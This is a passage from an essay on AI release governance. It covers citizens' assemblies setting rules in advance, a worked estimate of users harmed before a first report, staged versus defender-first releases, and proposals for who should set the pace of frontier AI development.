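For harms like that, people's input can only be useful if it is written as a rule in advance. The blog post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes assemblies as well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. It describes them as badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs specialists, speed and sometimes information too dangerous to share. For emergencies, it suggests that an assembly set limits on what officials may do and that officials then act within them.

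A hospital could use this division for its AI scribe. Before the launch, a panel of patients might decide that any nurse can switch the scribe off, that doctors then go back to typing their own notes, and that the hospital must tell affected patients within a week. If the scribe starts mixing up records at two in the morning, a nurse can switch it off without convening the panel. The panel meets a month later to check whether the hospital followed the rules.

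Rules written in advance can miss risks that nobody imagined, so they need a review date and a default action for situations they don't cover. Switching the system off when in doubt is a reasonable default for an AI scribe, but would be a poor one for a system that controls a ventilator.

### How many people are harmed before the first report

All the numbers in this example are invented. A new version of a chatbot harms someone in one conversation in 100,000, and 1% of the people harmed report it. On average, then, the developer gets one report per 10 million conversations. With h as the harm rate, r as the reporting rate and n as the number of conversations,

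chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − h × r)ⁿ

The chance of at least one report reaches 95% after about 3 / (h × r) conversations, where h is the chance that a conversation harms someone and r is the chance that a harmed person reports it. Here that is 30 million conversations, by which point the chatbot has harmed about 300 people. On average, it harms about 100 people before the first report, but a safety team shouldn't plan around the average.

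The number of people harmed before the 95% point is n × h, or 3 / r, so it doesn't depend on the harm rate or the size of the release. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day reaches 30 million in about seven hours, and one with a million a day takes a month, but in both cases about 300 people are harmed before the developer can be 95% sure of a report.

A larger release harms more people between the report's arrival and the version's withdrawal. Suppose the developer takes three days to confirm the problem and withdraw the version. At 100 million conversations a day, the chatbot harms about 3,000 more people in that time. At a million a day, it harms about 30.

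The example assumes that people report at once and that staff take the first report seriously. If the fault shows up only as a pattern across reports, far more people are harmed before staff detect it. The alarm about older users in the earlier example took about 75 reports, which at a 1% reporting rate means about 7,500 people harmed. That might be tolerable if the harm is a rude answer.

A lack of reports is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After 30 million conversations without a report, the developer can be fairly confident that the chatbot causes harm in fewer than one in 100,000, provided that 1% of the people harmed report it. If only 0.1% do, the rate could still be one in 10,000.

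### What staged release and better reporting each achieve

Staged release means giving a new version to a small share of users first and widening access in steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as a way to reduce risk, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls the staged rollout of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the standard example of using time as a policy tool. The table compares staged release with a higher reporting rate, using the same invented harm rate and a three-day response.

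| Conversations a day | Reporting rate | Time to a 95% chance of a report | Harmed by then | Harmed during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1% | 7 hours | 300 | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| 100 million | 10% | 45 minutes | 30 | 3,000 | 3,030 |
| 1 million | 1% | 30 days | 300 | 30 | 330 |
| 1 million | 10% | 3 days | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Better reporting limits the harm done before staff know about a problem, and staging limits the harm done while they respond. At full release, a better reporting form would spare only 270 of 3,300 people from harm, whereas cutting the response time from three days to one would spare 2,000. In a small first stage, the form matters more than the speed of the response.

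A stage also has to last long enough to produce reports. With a million conversations a day and a 1% reporting rate, a one-day stage has about a 10% chance of producing a report. Without one, the developer would see nothing wrong and give the faulty version to everybody.

But a 30-day stage does more harm if the new version is the safer one. If the current version harms two people in every 100,000 conversations and the update harms one, keeping the other 99 million daily conversations on the old version for 30 days harms about 30,000 people whom the update would have spared. If 10% of people report problems, the developer needs only a three-day stage, and the figure falls to about 3,000. A higher reporting rate therefore reduces the harm caused by waiting, which seems to me the best argument for spending money to raise it. An urgent fix may still warrant a shorter stage than an ordinary update,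 as long as the developer has tested it for new faults.

Staging matters most when the last step is permanent. Unlike a chatbot, model weights can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore recommends gradually increasing access before a full open release, so the developer can watch for risks and adjust its safeguards while it still controls the model.

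### When the first stage leaves out the people harmed

Suppose the fault affects only people who write in Somali, who account for 1% of conversations. It harms one in 1,000 of those, which is still one in 100,000 overall. If the first stage is open only to English speakers, it can run for a month without harming anyone. The developer then widens access with confidence, and the fault harms about 3,300 people, the same number as if there had been no first stage. If Somali speakers report only 0.1% of problems, the number harmed is about 6,000.

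This could easily happen by accident. A company that starts with paying subscribers leaves out everyone on the free plan, and one that starts with volunteers gets people who like new software. Even a representative first stage isn't enough if the developer measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

Including Somali speakers at their normal 1% share brings the number of people harmed back to about 330. Giving them 10% of the first stage would produce a report in about three days instead of 30, but it would harm about 600 people, because more Somali speakers would be using the faulty version during the response. They would bear this added harm so that the process could move faster for everyone else. It would be fairer to pay Somali speakers to test the version beforehand, provided they know its answers may be wrong and don't act on them.

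Some affected people don't use the system, so no choice of users will cover them. During the first stage of an AI scribe's release, for example, the hospital should phone a sample of patients and check their medicines with them.

### Letting defenders go first

With security tools, who gets access first can matter more than how many people get it. Landolt and colleagues modelled a developer's release as a game. The developer picks a period during which only defenders have the new model, and defenders and attackers then race to patch or exploit each software flaw. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. An attacker needs only a working exploit, and can get one by studying the patch.

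Because the defender's path is longer, giving both sides the same model at once doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off. Giving defenders early access does help, and in the paper's calculations it worked better than either releasing the model to the public immediately or withholding it from everyone.

The reasoning is convincing, but the numbers are uncertain. A panel of language models estimated each side's abilities, and the game assumes that defenders can see everything the attacker does. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds that a head start is worth less if attackers have a substitute or if the chosen defenders protect few of the systems at risk.

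A developer could also use this period to consult people. While security teams use the new model to patch browsers, a panel could consider what the public version should refuse to do. The drawback is that somebody has to choose which defenders get access, and a small charity that runs its own website is unlikely to be chosen. IHRB warns that restricted releases to selected companies are intensifying concern about concentrated power.

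### Who should set the pace

"Pace" can mean how quickly companies build more capable models or how quickly they change the products people already use. The public argument in late 2026 is mostly about model development, but whoever controls its pace largely decides how much time there is to consult people about product changes.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang note that several company heads say they want to slow down but can't do it alone. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, which feeds everyone, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, but they take the hare when they doubt that the others will stay.

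Suppose, using invented payoffs, that a country gets 4 if both it and its rival slow down, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Each side therefore needs reassurance that the other will slow down, and Landemore and Tang say that this takes verification and a witness everyone finds credible. Evaluators that the labs bring in can't be that witness for a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of labs and states.

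But governments may not see the race as a stag hunt. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, a country does best by racing, whatever its rival does, and no witness can change that. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A leader who believes this values the lead more than a shared slowdown. An assembly might help change his voters' minds, but that takes longer than reassuring him.

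Landemore concedes that time is a difficulty. Her plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* has three tiers: a worldwide consultation through chatbots, which could produce a draft within months, then live online deliberation, then national assemblies and a global one. Later tiers could replace what earlier ones produced. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and that the final text would not be enforceable in court. The first tier would also depend on products from the companies whose speed is in question. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a broader criticism, that research on AI and democracy should pay less attention to temporary groups chosen by lottery and more to the lasting publics that shape how people behave.

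On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

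They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. A shared measure would make promises easier to compare. But connecting a chatbot to somebody's email greatly increases the damage it can do without changing its perplexity, so perplexity can't show when a product needs new input from the people it affects.

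A more basic weakness is that nothing in the proposal would stop a lab that ignored it. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. It says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but offers no way to decide. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* points out that even getting the labs to agree will be hard.

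A developer acting alone can stop a training run or withdraw a version faster than anyone else, and OpenAI has done both without an order from a regulator. Only the developer can act on a fault the same day it is discovered.

But the people deciding how much harm is acceptable gain from the release and bear little of the harm. Altman recently argued that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn't in the Room*, quotes him and replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Any chatbot that people use will harm someone, so some trade-off is unavoidable, but the objection is to who makes it. Companies also try to influence the rules that would bind them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, welcomed some of OpenAI's policy ideas in Fortune's *Sam Altman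 says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), but pointed to OpenAI executives' lobbying through a political group that favours the industry.

**Governments.** Voters can remove a government, and a government can bind every company in its territory at once, so none has to fear losing ground to a domestic rival. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for something similar across borders, an international body able to slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

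But governments are racing each other too. The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, although between 55% and 77% of American adults in five polls said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Kornbluh quotes the president as saying that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Governments also answer only to their own voters, even though a chatbot trained in California can harm someone in Nairobi.

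For everyday releases, a regulator could still require a developer to publish its measured reporting rate and the make-up of its first stage before giving a new version to everyone. The regulator could do this without settling the pace of the whole field, and developers that wanted to move faster would then have a reason to hear from more of the people they harm.
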